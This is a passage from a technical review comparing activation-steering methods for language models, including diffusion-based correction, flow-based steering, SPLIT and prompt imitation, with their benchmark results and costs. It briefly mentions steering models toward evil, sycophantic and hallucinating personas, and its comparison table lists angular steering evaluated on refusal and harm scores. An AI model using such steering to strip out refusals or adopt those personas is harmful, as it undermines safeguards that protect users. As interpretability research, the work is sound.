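Real hidden states have more structure than a normal distribution, and the diffusion model can use that structure to restore some of what the noise hides. Luo and colleagues measured the remaining damage by passing unsteered states through the same procedure. This raised Llama 8B's prediction loss by 0.0513, compared with 0.1976 for an SAE's reconstructions. If the losses are in nats, as is usual, perplexity rose by about 5% and 22%. The comparison with the SAE depends on the amount of noise, since with no noise the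 diffusion model would return the original state. But Luo and colleagues used the same noise level, t = 0.5, for steering, so 0.0513 is a fair estimate of how much the correction raises the loss on states that don't need it.

The diffusion model was trained on states from the base version of Llama 8B. On the chat version, its added loss was 0.0860, still well below the SAE's 0.2224.

### How realistic are the generated states?

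Luo and colleagues also used the diffusion model to generate 50,000 states from pure noise. For Llama 8B, the Fréchet distance between generated and natural states was 5.93, compared with 6.91 for SAE reconstructions and a floor of 2.60 between two samples of natural states. The diffusion model closed about 23% of the gap between the SAE and the floor. For Llama 1B, the distance was 0.53 for the largest diffusion model and 1.99 for the SAE, with a floor of 0.22, so the diffusion model closed about 82% of the gap. Both comparisons favored the SAE because its reconstructions started from real states.

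These distances are for states the diffusion model generated from scratch. The study doesn't report how far corrected steered states are from natural ones, so the evidence that the correction returns steered states to the manifold is indirect.

### Stronger concepts at equal fluency

Luo and colleagues tested the correction on steering with 500 SAE features, steering toward evil, sycophantic and hallucinating personas (200 answers for each), and steering toward positive sentiment. For each method, they varied the steering coefficient and plotted the concept's strength against fluency, usually with another language model as the judge. With the correction, the concept was stronger at the same fluency in all three settings.

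The correction seems to undo part of the steering. In the evil persona examples, a coefficient of 3 with the correction gave the same fluency as a coefficient of 2 without it. For sentiment, the matching coefficients were 1.6 and 1.2. But weaker steering alone can't explain the improvement, because the comparison covers the whole range of coefficients, including smaller ones for the uncorrected method.

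Outputs with equal fluency can still read poorly. The published persona examples score 34 out of 100 for fluency, and those for SAE features score 0.56 out of 2 without the correction and 0.65 with it. The correction helped most when the steering vector was at least as long as the hidden state, which is also when ordinary steering does the most damage. Luo and colleagues compare it only with uncorrected steering, so it is unclear how much of the gain would come from a correction that needs less compute, such as shrinking the displacement in directions where natural states hardly vary.

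Larger diffusion models did better. For Llama 1B, the training loss followed

loss = 0.52 + 435.1 × C^(−0.169)

where C is the number of arithmetic operations in training. The loss can't fall below 0.52 on this curve, and halving the remaining gap takes about 60 times as much computation. The largest run used roughly 2 × 10¹⁹ operations, which leaves a gap of about 0.24. Steering results improved along with the loss, though Luo and colleagues show this only for sentiment steering with long vectors in one small model.

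### A natural state, but the wrong one

The main risk of this method is that it can turn a steered state into a natural state for the wrong day. Suppose steering leaves the state at the centre of the weekday circle. Mixing it with noise moves it in a random direction, and a perfect diffusion model then moves it straight outwards until it reaches the circle. The result is a natural state, but the noise determines which day it represents, and every day is equally likely. A state that steering had pushed outwards past Thursday would fare better because it would usually still point towards the right part of the circle.

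The diffusion model has learned which states are common, but it isn't told which state the experimenter wanted or which prompt the language model is processing. Luo and colleagues suggest giving it the original, unsteered state as an extra input, which would reduce the loss of information. They also list modelling several tokens together as future work. The diffusion model currently processes each token's state separately, so it can't detect that a natural Thursday state conflicts with the Monday states around it, and its corrections at neighbouring tokens may disagree.

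The method also takes a lot of computation. The diffusion model for Llama 8B has 3.4 billion parameters and runs about 20 times per token, which takes roughly eight times as much computation as Llama itself.

### Flow-based steering

The Generative Latent Prior repairs a state after someone has steered it. Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Steering Vector*, train a network to do the steering. Their method, FLAS, takes the hidden state h, a time t and a written description c of the concept, and predicts a velocity u(h, t, c). It then moves the state in N steps,

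h_{k+1} = h_k + (T/N) u(h_k, kT/N, c)

where T sets the strength. If u were constant, this would be ordinary steering with coefficient T. Because u depends on the current state, different tokens move in different ways and the path can bend.

Each training example contains a prompt, a concept and an answer that shows the concept, and the data cover about 16,000 concepts. The network is trained to steer the state so that the frozen language model predicts that answer. A small penalty discourages the network from moving states in the same direction for every concept. FLAS doesn't need contrasting negative examples, and because it takes a description of the concept as input, it can steer towards concepts that weren't in its training data.

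On 100 unseen AxBench concepts, it scored 1.015 out of 2 overall in Gemma 2 2B, compared with 0.762 for instructions in the prompt. In Gemma 2 9B, the scores were 1.113 and 1.091. The difference is large in the 2B model, but in the 9B model it is smaller than the error expected from the choice of concepts, which Jin and colleagues put at about 0.04 for the 2B model.

They found that the learned paths bend sharply. The early steps point in a direction shared across concepts, and the later ones move towards a region specific to each concept. With a single step, the score fell from 1.015 to 0.837. They take this as evidence that effective steering has to be curved.

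However, the language model receives only the final state, not the points along the path, so a straight jump to the same end point would have exactly the same effect. Taking three steps also means running the network three times, so the extra computation may explain the gain. Two or three copies of the network with three steps did no better than one copy, but Jin and colleagues don't report three copies with a single step, which would be the fairest comparison. The objective keeps the path and its end point near natural states only to the extent that unnatural states make the desired answer harder to predict.

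### An objective that stops pushing

SPLIT changes how a steering vector is trained and leaves the intervention itself as it was. Xu and colleagues based it on their separation of preference from utility, and it uses the same kind of matched answers. Let L₊ be the model's loss on the answer that shows the concept and L₋ its loss on the opposite answer, so a lower loss means a more probable answer. The objective is

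λ₊L₊ + λ₋L₋ + κ max(0, m − (L₋ − L₊))

The first two terms are meant to preserve utility by rewarding the steered model for being able to write either answer. The last term rewards a preference for the first answer, but only until the gap between the losses reaches the margin m. With m = 1, losses of 2.0 and 2.5 give a gap of 0.5 and a penalty of 0.5κ. Once L₋ rises to 3.0, the penalty is zero and this term gives no reward for widening the gap further. Similarly, in patching, squared error gave DAS a fixed target, which stopped it from overshooting at the last hidden state.

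SPLIT vectors scored 1.65 overall on AxBench in both Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The best earlier objective, RePS, scored 1.56 in Gemma and 1.64 in Qwen, so the gain in Qwen is negligible for a test with 80 prompts. When the researchers trained changes to Gemma's weights instead of vectors, RePS scored slightly higher overall than SPLIT in both variants they tried. SPLIT had the highest power-seeking score in all six comparisons, but some margins were as small as 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 4.

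Xu and colleagues derive SPLIT from a theory about the activation manifold, but its objective contains no measure of distance from the manifold. Even a clear improvement would show only that training for both answers and stopping at a margin helps.

### Imitating a prompt

The hidden states that a prompt produces are natural in the strictest sense, so they make a good target for steering. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) train a simple intervention to copy an instruction's effect on the hidden states. To measure this effect, they have the model answer a question with an added instruction, such as to be sycophantic, then run the same answer through the model without the instruction. The effect at each token is the difference between the two hidden states.

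This effect was strong at some tokens and almost absent at others, whereas ordinary steering adds the same vector at every token. Spherical steering with a fixed γ is no closer to what a prompt does, because it gives every token the same cosine with the concept.

Heyman and Vandeputte therefore let the strength depend on the state:

h′ = h + α max(0, w·h + b) z

They train w, b and z, while α still sets the overall strength. If w·h + b is 1.5 at one token and −0.4 at the next, the first state moves by 1.5αz and the second doesn't move. Training requires only pairs of prompts with and without the instruction, because the model writes the answers itself. The researchers can also discard answers that are incoherent or don't show the behaviour, so the method learns only from cases where the prompt worked.

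One training objective is the squared distance between the steered and prompted states, summed over the steered layer and all later layers. This is similar to the counterfactual latent loss that Grant and colleagues proposed for patching, but it also penalizes differences in later layers. The match can't be perfect, because a real instruction may change the state in many directions and the steering formula allows only one.

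The other objective makes the desired answer more probable without taking the hidden states into account. It can give better results for behaviours that don't fit a single direction well, so states closer to the prompted ones don't always produce better text.

The method did better than existing steering methods on three benchmarks, especially among coherent answers. It also compared favourably with prompting on AxBench and on personas. According to the conference summary of *Steer Like the LLM*, it handles single instructions and can't yet replace a full system prompt.

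### Data, cost and evidence

The table compares the methods. "Nothing" in the third column means that no part of the state has to stay the same.

| Method | Data | Cost while running | What it keeps fixed | Evaluation | Distance to natural states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angular steering | 416 harmful and 512 harmless prompts | Very low | Length, and everything outside the plane | Refusal and harm scores, benchmarks, perplexity | Not measured |
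| Spherical steering, as in the angle-norm study | 256 contrasting pairs per concept | Very low | Length, and the direction of the part unrelated to the concept | Task scores, perplexity, a knowledge test | Not measured |
| Generative Latent Prior | One billion unlabelled states, plus a steering vector | Roughly eight times the model's own computation | Nothing | Language-model judge | Measured for generated states, not for steered ones |
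| FLAS | Examples of about 16,000 concepts | 1.4 to 1.5 times the normal generation time | Nothing | Language-model judge | Not measured |
| SPLIT | Matched positive and negative answers | Very low for a vector | Nothing except the direction of the change | Accuracy, language-model judge | Assumed from a fitted curve |
| Prompt imitation | Pairs of prompts with and without an instruction | Very low | The direction of the change | Benchmarks for steering and instructions | Used as one training objective |

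Most of these studies show only that the text improves or that strengthening the concept does less harm. Prompt imitation comes closest to treating natural states as a target. It needs no assumption about the concept's shape, but it needs a prompt that already produces the behaviour. The Generative Latent Prior is the only method here that models natural states in general. The learned paths of Oozeer and colleagues also need no labels for individual prompts, but their study measures how natural the outputs are, not the hidden states.

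The methods can't be ranked by their scores either, even when two studies use the same benchmark. Difference-of-means steering in Gemma 2 9B scores 1.06 overall on AxBench in Xu and colleagues' comparison but 0.32 in Jin and colleagues'. Xu and colleagues used only ten concepts, while Jin and colleagues took their figure from the original benchmark. SPLIT's score of 1.65 therefore doesn't show that it steers better than FLAS, which scored 1.11.
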